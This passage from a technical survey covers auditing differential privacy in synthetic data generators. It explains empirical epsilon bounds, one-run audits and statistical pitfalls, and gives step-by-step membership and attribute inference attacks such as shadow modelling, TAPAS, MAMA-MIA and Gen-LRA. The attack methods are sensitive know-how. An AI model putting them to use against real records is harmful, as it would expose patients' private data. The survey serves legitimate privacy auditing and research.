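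Besides those 2,000 test models, the team trained 6,000 shadow models for the attack classifier and 2,000 models for choosing the threshold, a total of 10,000 per experiment. On a 32-core server, with a census table cut down to 11 columns, training took 35 minutes for the fastest PrivBayes implementation and more than 14 hours for the original version of MST. Showing an ε of 10 would take about 81,000 error-free runs per dataset, or ten days of computing for MST at that speed, and training a large language model that many times is infeasible.

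### When the noise is Gaussian

Auditors can get much more from the same runs if they know what kind of noise the mechanism adds. They first convert the two error limits into a lower bound on μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{emp}}=\Phi^{-1}(1-\bar\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\beta)$$

They then fix δ and solve the following equation for ε:

$$\delta=\Phi\big(\tfrac{\mu}{2}-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\big)-e^{\varepsilon}\Big[1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{\mu}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\big)\Big]$$

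For the attack with a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 5% in 1,000 runs per dataset, this gives a μ of 0.90. At δ = 0.00001, that μ corresponds to an ε of about 3.9, compared with 1.4 from the general formula.

The general formula is weaker because a Gaussian mechanism comes close to its stated ε only in rare outputs, far out in the tails. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Over unlimited trials, an attack reaches a TPR of about 31% at an FPR of 23%. No attack on this mechanism can do better at that FPR, yet the general formula gives an ε of only 0.3, which could be mistaken for a sign of a weak attack or an overcautious proof. The μ formula gives about 0.25, which is the mechanism's actual μ. It infers the tails from more common outputs, much as someone who knows that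 data are normally distributed can use the mean and variance of a modest sample to estimate how often extreme values occur, even if the sample contains none.

In one test on DP-SGD with a worst-case dataset, the general formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical epsilon, while the μ conversion needed 1,000.

The table gives the smallest number of error-free runs per dataset that can show a given ε with 95% confidence, at δ = 0.00001.

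| ε to show | General formula | μ conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 204 | 10 |
| 8 | about 11,000 | 17 |
| 10 | about 81,000 | 22 |

Real audits need more runs than this, because no attack is perfect against a mechanism with the right amount of noise. At ε = 10, the best attack on Gaussian noise gets 16% of its answers wrong. Annamalai and colleagues say the general formula needs millions of observations at that ε.

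The μ conversion is valid only if the mechanism's trade-off curve is Gaussian. Randomised response, which reports a secret bit correctly with a fixed probability and flips it otherwise, has a different curve. With a true ε of 1.8, it can produce a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 5%. The μ conversion would give an ε of 3.9, and the auditor would falsely report a violation. PrivBayes adds Laplace noise, so Annamalai and colleagues used the general formula for it and kept the μ conversion for MST and DPWGAN. Random batches also make the curve of DP-SGD non-Gaussian, so Nasr and colleagues compute it numerically.

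### Auditing with one training run

Even 22 runs per dataset are too many when a single run costs millions of dollars. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor prepares *m* canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for instance by how well the model predicts it. The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest-scoring canaries and "out" for the lowest-scoring ones, and abstains on the rest.

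If the training is ε-DP with δ = 0, the accuracy limit for even odds applies to every coin. Each guess is right with probability at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), even if the auditor already knows how all the other coins landed. Among *r* guesses, the number of correct ones is then no more likely to reach any given value than it would be if each guess were right independently with exactly that probability. If the auditor got *v* right, the empirical epsilon is the largest ε for which

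$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\left(r,\tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)\ge v\right]\le 0.05.$$

Earlier auditors also attacked many records in one model, but they had to assume that the scores were independent, which they are not. This proof requires only the coin flips to be independent.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. At ε = 1.63, each guess is right at most 83.6% of the time, so the chance of 90 or more correct guesses is at most 5%. Smaller values of ε make that result even less likely, so the true ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. The raw ratio of 90 right to 10 wrong would give a higher estimate of ln 9, or about 2.2. With 900 right out of 1,000, the lower bound rises to 2.0. The number of guesses also limits the bound, which is only 3.5 even if all 100 guesses are right. If δ is above zero, the 5% calculation needs an extra term of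 up to 2*m*δ.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. They planted 5,000 canary gradients and observed every training step. For theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured epsilons of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

### Why one run gives loose results

Some of the gap comes from the proof. Steinke and colleagues imagine 100,000 coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1 and published with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor who guesses every flip gets about 69% right, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.8. Abstaining on the unclear cases works better. If the auditor guesses only the 1,510 most extreme values, 1,439 are right and the bound rises to 2.675, the best the method can do here.

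The remaining gap comes mostly from δ. The theorem must cover every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, including contrived ones that run normally 95% of the time and leak more in the other 5% of runs. With the numbers above, such an algorithm could reveal the answers to about 1.3% of the guesses in a bad run, which is over 1,000 times δ. Ordinary training is very unlikely to do this, but Steinke and colleagues see no general way to rule it out.

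Other losses have nothing to do with δ. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate them with three algorithms that have no finite ε at all:

- One publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns the answer for one canary and has to guess blindly on the others.
- One publishes the whole dataset, but only on rare occasions. A single run will probably miss the event.
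- One publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the coins but one can work out the last, but the auditor knows none of them.

In all three cases the auditor does little better than chance. The standard many-run audit would approach the true ε with the right pair of datasets and enough runs, though the rare event could require a great many runs. Keinan and colleagues call the third problem interference and find it the main obstacle for DP-SGD, where every update sums the gradients of many canaries.

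Planting more canaries does not always tighten the audit. When Steinke and colleagues looked only at the final model, too few canaries gave too little evidence, but too many made the audit looser, which they explain by the model's inability to memorise them all. *UniAud* (2025) also describes one-run black-box audits as significantly looser than white-box ones.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, keep the coin flips but calculate the limit from a whole trade-off curve. The auditor assumes a curve, such as that of μ-GDP for a particular μ, and calculates how many correct guesses it allows. If the attack makes more, the auditor rejects the curve. The gain has the same source as in the many-run μ conversion, and the result likewise depends on the assumed type of curve. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*,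 also use trade-off curves and report tight results for (ε, δ)-DP algorithms, which they say no earlier one-run method achieved under any settings. A sharper limit does not remove interference, which reduces the number of correct guesses.

One-run audits also have to be planned before training, because they randomly assign which records the model trains on. A hospital that has already trained its generator can no longer do this. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing without this random assignment, which the other audits need to be valid. According to Dorseuil and colleagues, such audits either rely on records that the model never saw or correct for changes over time between the training records and the comparison records.

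### Choosing the threshold on the test data

The most common statistical mistake is to try many thresholds on the test runs and report the one with the highest empirical epsilon. The 95% confidence level applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and picking the highest of many results favors thresholds that did well partly by chance.

Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated earlier audits that had done this. The uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical epsilon up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed, which for a 95% audit would mean up to one time in five. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower. Few people had noticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated bound stays below the theoretical epsilon. The mistake matters most for tight audits, where it can lead an auditor to conclude that a correct implementation violates its privacy guarantee.

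Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the threshold after seeing the results is technically invalid, but argued that every threshold gives the same μ for a Gaussian mechanism. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true only with unlimited data. The same problem arises in a one-run audit when the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the results. Steinke and colleagues did this in their experiments, so their four measured values are somewhat too high for the stated 95% confidence, though they called the issue minor.

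The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on separate runs, as Annamalai and colleagues did. The auditor can instead apply a Bonferroni correction, which means fixing a short list of thresholds beforehand and making each confidence limit stricter. For a perfect attack with 500 runs per dataset, a list of 20 thresholds lowers the maximum measurable epsilon from 4.9 to 4.3, while setting aside half the runs lowers it to 4.2. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once by adding the same margin to every error rate. With 1,000 runs per dataset the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is far too wide for an attack that depends on a very low FPR. The inequality also requires independent scores, so it does not work for one-run audits.

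### Reporting the wrong number

Many studies summarise an attack by its average accuracy or its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Neither average accuracy nor AUC can replace ε, because both average over thresholds or people, while DP limits the worst case.

Two attacks with the same AUC of 0.51 can correspond to very different values of ε. Suppose the first identifies the target with certainty in 2% of the runs that include it and gives no information in the others. In 1,000 runs per dataset, it would typically score 20 hits and no false alarms, which shows an ε of at least 1.2, and more runs would raise this bound. The second attack relies on a tiny Gaussian shift in every run. If the mechanism leaks nothing else, its ε is about 0.1 at δ = 0.00001.

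AUC is still useful for ranking. Annamalai and colleagues used it to pick the most vulnerable of 100 candidate records, with 64 repetitions each, before starting the audit. To check a privacy claim, an auditor needs an empirical epsilon or μ together with its δ and confidence level. The TPR at a fixed low FPR is also worth reporting because it describes the risk to the people the attack identifies.

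An empirical epsilon without a confidence limit is also hard to interpret. If an attack scores five true positives and one false positive in 100 runs per dataset, the raw ratio gives an epsilon of ln 5, or about 1.6. With Clopper-Pearson limits the empirical epsilon is zero, so the result is compatible with no leak. If there were no false positives, the raw ratio would be infinite.

Some auditors use Bayesian credible intervals instead of confidence intervals, which gives higher bounds from the same runs. With 2,000 test observations, Annamalai and colleagues found that credible intervals would raise the maximum auditable epsilon by only 0.51. Nasr and colleagues point out that the two kinds of interval quantify uncertainty differently, and that it is unclear whether the approximations behind credible intervals yield a sound lower bound. Bounds from the two methods are therefore not directly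 comparable.

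## Supervised membership attacks on synthetic tables

An empirical epsilon depends on how well the attack scores each output. A synthetic table is hard to score because it contains only rows, and one patient among a thousand may have shifted a few counts slightly. Most attacks on tables therefore learn the score from examples. The attacker simulates the release many times, with and without the patient's record, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of table apart. This technique, shadow modelling, comes from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) applied it to synthetic tables.

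### One patient and thousands of simulated releases

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the hospital's generator trained on the 103-year-old with malaria. The attacker knows her whole row, which algorithm the hospital ran, and how many rows went in and came out. The attacker also has reference data, meaning records of similar patients from somewhere else. The attack goes like this:

1. **Draw tables.** Draw many random tables from the reference data, each one row shorter than the hospital's.
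2. **Add the target to half of them.** Fill the last row with her record in half of the tables and with a random patient in the rest.
3. **Train shadow generators.** Run the hospital's algorithm on every table with the hospital's settings.
4. **Sample.** Generate a synthetic table from each shadow generator and label it "in" or "out".
5. **Summarise.** Turn each synthetic table into a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector.
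6. **Train a classifier** on the labelled vectors.
7. **Apply it to the real release.** Compute the same features for the hospital's synthetic table and read off the classifier's score for "in".

(Stadler and colleagues train on each table twice, once as drawn and once with the target added.)

The finished classifier works only for the target patient, so attacking another patient requires new shadow generators. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) trained 4,000 shadow generators per target, and each attack took between 1.5 and 6 hours. At that speed, testing every record in a table of 1,000 could take up to 250 days.

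Researchers measure the attack by repeating the last step on test releases for which they know whether the target was a member. Meeus and colleagues used 200 such releases per target, built from records the attacker had never seen. The attacker does not know the other 999 records, which change from one test to the next, so it is weaker than the attacker DP guards against.

### Which features carry the signal

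A classifier cannot easily learn from whole synthetic tables, because they are large and much of their variation is sampling noise. The features have to preserve the target record's effect on the table and discard other variation.

Stadler and colleagues tried three sets of features: simple summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of each column; a histogram of each column; and the correlations between pairs of columns. They attacked three generators without DP. IndHist samples every column independently from its histogram, BayNet is a Bayesian network, in effect PrivBayes without the noise, and CTGAN is a GAN designed for tables. Each training table held 1,000 records, drawn from either Texas hospital data or US census data. Five targets were random records, and five were outliers, such as patients with unusually high charges.

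The measure of attack success is the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The random records were almost perfectly safe. For four of the five outliers in the Texas data, an attacker using summary statistics had an average advantage above 0.2 against all three generators. For one outlier, the advantage against CTGAN was above 0.995, so the attacker almost always knew whether that patient was in the training data.

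The features that worked were hard to predict. Against IndHist on the census data, summary statistics gave an advantage of at most 0.36. Correlations raised the maximum to more than 0.68, on a different record, even though IndHist does not model correlations. A hospital therefore cannot assume a feature is useless to an attacker just because its generator was not designed to preserve it.

*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an open-source toolbox of attacks, replaced these general summaries with features specific to the target. Each feature is a counting query that measures the share of synthetic rows matching the target on a random subset of columns. For the 103-year-old, one query might count rows with her age and diagnosis, and another rows with her postcode and month of admission. Meeus and colleagues, who used 100,000 such queries per target, give two reasons why this works.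 If the generator preserves the counts, each count is higher by one on average when her record is in the training data. Her record's influence is also likely to be local, producing extra rows that share some of her values. Histograms and correlations dilute this effect among all the other patients.

### Choosing whom to attack

Since each target takes hours of computing, auditors can test only a few, and the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of attack. Stadler and colleagues chose some of their outliers because they had a single rare value. Houssiau and colleagues chose the record with the lowest likelihood, treating the columns as independent. That method can miss a patient whose age and diagnosis are each common but almost never occur together.

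Meeus and colleagues instead attack the records with the largest average distance to their five nearest neighbours in the private data. They use a version of cosine distance that handles both categories and numbers. The table gives the average AUC of the counting-query attack on ten targets per method, for two generators without DP. Synthpop builds a synthetic table column by column with decision trees.

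| How the targets were chosen | Synthpop, UK census | BayNet, UK census | Synthpop, US census | BayNet, US census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| One rare value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Against BayNet on the UK census, the attack had an AUC of 0.54 on random records and 0.86 on isolated ones, so an auditor who attacked only random records would have found BayNet almost safe. On average, the distance method beat the best of the other three methods by 7.2 percentage points. Changing the number of neighbours between 1 and 50 made little difference.

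The method needs the private table, so it suits an auditor better than an outsider. It also does not tell the hospital how to fix the problem. Removing the most isolated patients might only expose the next most isolated, as earlier work on classifiers suggests. Meeus and colleagues left open whether that also happens with synthetic data.

### The same attacks on generators with DP

Stadler and colleagues also attacked published code for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1. At that ε, the advantage should be at most about 0.105 (*e*^0.1 − 1), but it was above 0.9 for two of the five outliers in the Texas data.

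The algorithms were sound, but the code read the range of each numeric column and the list of possible categories directly from the private records, a step the privacy proof did not cover. If the 103-year-old is the oldest patient, for example, the highest age the generator can produce depends on whether she is in the data. Stadler and colleagues patched both programs to take the ranges and categories as separate input. For the Texas data, these came from the public data description and records from another year. The attacker's advantage was then within the limit for most outliers. They suspected that the few exceptions were due to other faults in the code or an overlap between the training data and the data that supplied the ranges.

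The patch, which takes the ranges from outside the training data, made the synthetic data much less accurate. For PrivBayes at ε = 10, it raised the error in one average hospital charge from about 34,000 to 621,000. With ranges from the private data, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.65 on three of the five outliers at every ε tested. A hospital with unusual data may have no good outside source for the ranges, so it would be tempted to keep taking them from the private data.

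With the patched PrivBayes, one Texas outlier had an advantage of 0.23 at ε = 10 and 0.03 at ε = 1. Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern using counting queries on their isolated targets. Their attack worked quite well at ε = 100, still identified some records at ε = 10 and failed at ε = 1. Even at ε = 10, these attacks performed far below the limit the guarantee sets.

Houssiau and colleagues measured that gap for MST at ε = 10. They gave the attacker all 499 other records and asked which of two candidates was the remaining one. They trained the attacks on 1,000 simulated synthetic tables and tested them on 2,500. The attack using counting queries reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the one using the features of Stadler and colleagues. The 95% interval for the empirical epsilon was 0.86 to 1.39.

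They suggest that the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the two randomly chosen datasets may be easier to protect than the worst pair. Part of the gap may also come from their use of the general formula, rather than from the attack or the algorithm. For Gaussian noise, which Annamalai and colleagues assumed for MST, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a μ of 0.74, or an ε of about 3.1 at δ = 0.00001.

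### Attacking without reference data

A common objection to shadow modelling is that attackers seldom have a second dataset from the same population, such as more records of one hospital's patients. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) replaced this reference data with synthetic data. They tested the attack on BayNet and Synthpop, both without DP, targeting ten isolated records per dataset, each with an even chance of being in the training data.

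An attacker with real reference data was right 77.1% of the time. An attacker who could draw unlimited synthetic rows from the hospital's generator, and built the shadow tables from them, was right 65.5% of the time. The weakest attacker had only the published table, trained a second generator on it, and sampled shadow tables from that generator. This attacker was right 62.8% of the time.

Some of the loss comes from what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If the 103-year-old was in the hospital's data, the published rows already carry her trace. Shadow tables built from those rows then contain her trace once when labelled "out" and twice when labelled "in". The classifier therefore learns to detect a second trace, but the real release contains only one.

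To see how much this matters, they built the shadow tables from a generator trained on the same data without the target. Accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real reference data. Nobody outside the hospital could run this version, because it needs the private records. Still, the result suggests that synthetic rows are good enough for building shadow tables if the double counting can be avoided.

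The attack also takes more computation with synthetic data, because each release needs its own shadow generators and classifier, whereas one classifier trained with real reference data works for every release of the same kind. Guépin and colleagues did not test generators with DP, though they expected similar trends.

### Scoring a record without shadow generators

The membership attack that takes the least computation measures the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row and classifies the target as a member if that distance is small. Distance to closest record is a poor membership signal, though it is also a popular privacy check. A synthetic row identical to a 30-year-old with a broken wrist is almost no evidence that this patient was in the training data, because a generator would produce such a row either way. Houssiau and colleagues point out that a match is a privacy problem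 only if it is more likely when the record was in the training data.

One remedy is to compare the synthetic data with reference data. An attack called DOMIAS estimates the density of each dataset around the target and takes the ratio. If synthetic rows are unusually dense around the 103-year-old compared with the general population, she was probably in the training data.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, go further with Gen-LRA (Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack). They ask how much better the reference data would explain the nearby synthetic rows if the target were added to it. Let *R* be the reference data, *x* the target and *S*ₖ(*x*) the *k* synthetic rows nearest to it. The score is

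$$\sum_{s\in S_k(x)}\Big[\ln \hat p_{R\cup\{x\}}(s)-\ln \hat p_R(s)\Big],$$

where p̂ is a density estimate that places a small bell curve on every record and averages the curves. Adding the target raises the density only near her. The score is therefore high when several synthetic rows lie close to her in a region where the reference data are sparse. If *k* is too small the attack misses some of these rows, and if it is too large it adds rows that have nothing to do with her. Ward and colleagues use *k* = 10.

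In one simulation, half of the synthetic rows were noisy copies of training records. When the copies were nearly exact, the nearest-row distance, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA with one neighbour (*k* = 1) all reached an AUC of about 0.69. With more noise, no single synthetic row was a reliable copy, and the distance attack and DOMIAS stopped working, while Gen-LRA with ten neighbours still worked. With heavy noise, every attack failed. The distance attack therefore detects little besides near-copies.

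They then compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic tables, made by nine generators from 35 datasets. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of the tables, more than twice the share of any other attack. The leakage was modest in absolute terms. Gen-LRA's AUC averaged 0.589 over the 100 tables where AUC was highest, and it identified 5.1% of members with no false positives over the 100 tables where that rate was highest.

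Only one of the nine generators, PATE-GAN, was differentially private. At ε = 1, Gen-LRA's average AUC against it was about 0.518, the lowest in the benchmark, and PATE-GAN's synthetic data were also the least useful. The theory behind Gen-LRA predicts this low AUC, because the expected gap between members and non-members grows with overfitting, and strong DP limits overfitting.

### Attacks fitted to one algorithm

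An attacker who knows the generation algorithm can find out which statistics it measured and examine only those. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) do this in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* with MAMA-MIA, an attack on generators that preserve marginals. An earlier version, in *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024), had separate attacks for MST and PrivBayes. The later paper also attacks Private-GSD and, in an appendix, RAP, two other DP generators that fit synthetic rows to noisy statistics.

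MST measures only some pairs of columns, and because of its noise it does not always choose the same ones. Golob and colleagues run MST about 50 times on random samples of reference data and record its choices. They stop each run as soon as it has chosen, before it generates any rows. If MST picks the pair of age and diagnosis in 48 of the 50 runs, it almost certainly measured that pair in the real data too. The attack then scores a target *t* by

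$$\zeta(t)=\sum_{F} w_F\,\frac{\hat P_{\text{synth}}(F(t))}{\hat P_{\text{ref}}(F(t))}.$$

Here *F* runs over the measured statistics, *w_F* is how often the algorithm chose that statistic, and the fraction compares how common the target's values are in the synthetic data and in the reference data. Suppose the target is a centenarian with malaria, and three in 10,000 synthetic rows have that pair of values, against one in 10,000 reference rows. The ratio is 3, and with a weight of 0.96 the pair adds 2.9 to her score. A pair that MST chose in only one run of 50 adds very little.

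MAMA-MIA uses shadow runs only to find where to look, and does not train a classifier on them. Golob and colleagues report that this cut the running time from days to minutes, while matching and sometimes exceeding the success rate of the leading attacks. MAMA-MIA also won the first SNAKE challenge, a competition to attack DP synthetic data. Golob and colleagues chose their targets at random, so attacking isolated records might reveal more leakage.

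Their attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and its ε, and has population data that include the hospital's patients but don't show which people are the patients. A large ε allows attacks to succeed under these conditions, and MAMA-MIA shows that some of these successes take little computation.

### Benchmarks across many generators

In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran membership attacks on nine generators trained on 48 public datasets. The attackers had the synthetic data and at most some reference data, and did not know the generator's algorithm. No attack was best on every synthetic table, so the benchmark keeps the result of the most successful one for each table.

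The generators that made the best data also leaked the most. RealTabFormer, a transformer that generates tables much as a language model generates text, had the highest average attack AUC, at 0.594, and exposed 5.3% of members with no false positives. PATE-GAN at ε = 1 had the lowest average AUC, at 0.536, and exposed 2.7% of members with no false positives. Generators trained on smaller datasets leaked somewhat more (the correlation between training set size and AUC was −0.24). Releasing two or three times as many synthetic rows changed the leakage only slightly.

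Luck inflates these averages somewhat, because the best of many attacks tends to score above 0.5 even when nothing leaks. With 1,000 members and 100 non-members, the AUC of a useless attack varies by about 0.03 around 0.5, and the best of ten independent useless attacks would average about 0.55. The effect is smaller for real attacks because they are correlated. The ranking of the generators is therefore more informative than how far each one's average is above 0.5.

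The benchmark also compared attack success with a common similarity metric, the share of synthetic records that lie closer to the training records than to other real records. A score of 0.5 should mean that the synthetic data are not biased toward the training data. Across all the synthetic tables, the correlation between this score and the best attack's AUC was only 0.225. TabSyn and TVAE both averaged 0.758, but with no false positives, attackers identified 4.3% of TabSyn's members and 3.0% of TVAE's. Even PATE-GAN at ε = 1 scored 0.742, perhaps because the training sets were much larger than the sets of other records.

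Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the Italian company Aindo, are more positive about such metrics in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. They inserted known risks into synthetic data, for example by adding real training rows, overfitting the generator or raising ε, and found that most metrics responded consistently. The two results are compatible, because distance metrics should respond to real rows copied into the release but can still miss the fainter traces that membership attacks use. Distance metrics also do not show which patients are exposed, and giving outsiders access to such metrics can help them reconstruct training records.

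In Synth-MIA's tests of PATE-GAN, on the ten datasets where attacks worked best, the best attack identified 19% of members with no false positives at ε = 1, and about 25% at ε = 5 and ε = 10. Ward and colleagues conclude that a generator with DP can fail to protect people. If the attack's true TPR were 19% at a true FPR of zero, the DP guarantee could not hold for any finite ε, because it would limit the TPR to at most about δ.

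But the measured rates do not by themselves show a broken guarantee. Ward and colleagues picked the ten datasets for their high leakage, and the best attack for each after seeing the results. The number of non-members also matters. A dataset of 500 rows leaves about 50 of them, and zero false positives among 50 is compatible with a true FPR of up to 5.8%, which would allow a TPR of about 16% at ε = 1. With 1,000 non-members, the same calculation allows a TPR of only 0.8%. The result is still a good reason to audit that implementation of PATE-GAN on the leaky datasets, with attacks and thresholds fixed in advance.

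The MIDST challenge, a 2025 competition, tested membership attacks on diffusion models trained without DP to generate tables. Some teams attacked the trained model and others only its synthetic data, and the organisers ranked them by TPR at an FPR of 10%. The winning team found that attacks designed for image diffusion models did poorly on tables, so it instead trained a small neural network on the diffusion model's errors at many noise levels. The results are evidence of what unprotected diffusion models leak, but they do not test any value of ε.

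### When a black-box attack fails

If the hospital runs a counting-query attack on its own generator and gets an AUC of 0.51, a better set of features might still find more leakage, just as counting queries found more than histograms and correlations on the same MST tables. The hospital may also have chosen targets with many near neighbours, or trained too few shadow generators for the classifier to detect a weak signal.

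Other causes lie in the set-up. The other records in each shadow table are usually random, whereas the worst case for DP may be an unusual table in which one record has a large effect. Sampling the synthetic rows also adds randomness that can hide the model's leakage from a black-box attacker. White-box audits of MST, which also use the fitted model, come much closer to MST's theoretical epsilon. A failed black-box attack therefore gives little evidence of what would happen if the hospital later published the model.

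In their work on Gen-LRA, Ward and colleagues reply that leakage depends on who is attacking. If an organisation publishes only synthetic rows and keeps the algorithm secret, attackers lack the information they need for shadow modelling. Shadow-modelling attacks would then measure the leakage from a different release, one that also disclosed the algorithm. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also consider the conditions for black-box attacks rare in practice. They cite European data protection law, under which identifiability depends on the means someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person.

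Secrecy about the algorithm is a weak defence, though. Golob and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. DP is designed to meet that rule, and a public body that wants outsiders to trust its ε will usually have to explain the calculation. It is public knowledge, for example, that Israel's Ministry of Health used PrivBayes for its birth records. The time an attack takes also counts under the European law, and MAMA-MIA cut it from days to minutes.

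An audit that assumes an uninformed attacker can help a hospital estimate what an insurer or a curious neighbour could learn from its release today. Ward and colleagues accept that such an audit is a poor way to verify a DP guarantee, which they write requires the strongest attacks available, however unrealistic.

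## Experiments that infer a missing attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a patient's row and wants the missing field, such as the diagnosis. The usual experiment needs no shadow generators:

1. **Split the columns.** Decide which fields the attacker knows, such as age, postcode and month of admission, and which one is hidden.
2. **Train.** Fit a classifier to the synthetic rows so that it predicts the hidden field from the known ones.
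3. **Apply.** Enter the target's known fields and read off the prediction.
4. **Score.** Compare the predictions with the real records.

Stadler and colleagues applied this design to synthetic tables and found that synthetic data did not protect every record from the attack. The experiment is easy to run, but its score is hard to interpret.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the hospital trains its generator on 1,000 patients and leaves out another 1,000 similar patients. In each group, 100 patients have lung disease. An insurer knows everyone's age, job and smoking history. It trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict lung disease and applies it to both groups.

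| | Patients in the training data | Patients kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled ill | 80 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Healthy patients labelled healthy | 810 of 900 | 812 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 84.6% |

The attack identifies 80 of the 100 ill patients, and 47% of the patients it labels ill are ill, compared with 10% of patients overall. Its 89% accuracy is a poor measure of this success, because an insurer who labelled everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for ill and healthy patients, is a better measure because labelling everyone healthy scores only 50%.

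Neither measure shows that the hospital exposed the patients whose records it used unless the two columns differ, and here the excess in balanced accuracy is 0.4 points. The insurer learned how lung disease varies with age and smoking, a pattern that predicts the disease equally well for people outside the generator's training data. The excess is also imprecise, because with only 100 ill patients in each group, chance alone can move it by about six points either way.

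*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an attack that infers income in a US census dataset. The attack's balanced accuracy was 0.73 to 0.75, whether it was trained on the real data or on synthetic data from CTGAN or TVAE. The paper concludes that synthetic data does not make attribute inference easier than real data does. This comparison is lenient because outsiders do not have the real data. It also cannot show whether the targets' own records contributed to the attack's accuracy.

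### Choosing a control

The simplest control is to guess the most common value for everyone. An attack that is no more accurate than this is not useful, and some published attacks are less accurate. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) re-ran earlier attacks on classifiers trained on census and hospital records. For race in the census data, guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, while one attack was right 65% of the time and two were right 6% of the time.

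A control group of held-out people, as in the hospital example, separates population patterns from what the generator learned about its training records. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues, 2023) traces this control to Giomi and colleagues, who built the Anonymeter toolkit. The method needs only one trained generator, but the result is an average over many people, which can hide a few who are badly exposed.

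Retraining the generator without the target measures how much including that person's record helps the attacker infer the missing attribute. Stadler and colleagues calculate the attacker's success when the target was in the training data minus their success when the target was absent. This comparison matches the definition of DP most closely, but it also takes the most computation, because the generator must be trained many times both with and without each target.

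Another option is to give the attacker fresh real records from the same population in place of the synthetic ones. This tests whether the release reveals more than general knowledge of the population does. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) does this for three methods without DP that build each synthetic row by combining neighbouring real rows. For SMOTE, the attacker did better with synthetic data than with fresh data on almost every column. Avatar was also vulnerable, though slightly less so, while for Simulant the fresh data worked better on most columns. Synthetic rows help an attacker more than fresh ones when the synthetic rows lie unusually close to the targets' own records.

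Snoke (2026) points out in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that a dataset covering a whole population, such as a census, leaves no one to hold out as a control group. Sampling the population first would create a control group, but the synthetic data would then describe only the sample, which may defeat the purpose of the release. Retraining without one person is still possible, because removing a single record from a census barely changes it.

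### The imputation argument

Jayaraman and Evans argue that most attribute inference attacks are a form of imputation, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to predict missing survey answers from the answers people did give. An attacker who already has enough similar records can predict the hidden field without the model.

These experiments attacked classifiers, not generators, using 925,128 Texas hospital records and 1,676,013 census records. Each experiment trained a neural network on 50,000 records from one dataset. The attacker then had to search 10,000 training records for the 100 people most likely to have a sensitive value. In the hospital data, the sensitive value was Hispanic ethnicity, which 28% of patients had.

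An attacker who only queried the network did no better than chance. A white-box attacker, who could see inside the network, looked for the ten neurons whose activity best tracked the sensitive value. For the hospital data, the table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct for attackers who already had different numbers of similar records.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation, no model | White-box attack, trained without DP | White-box attack, trained at ε = 1 |
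|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% | 48% |
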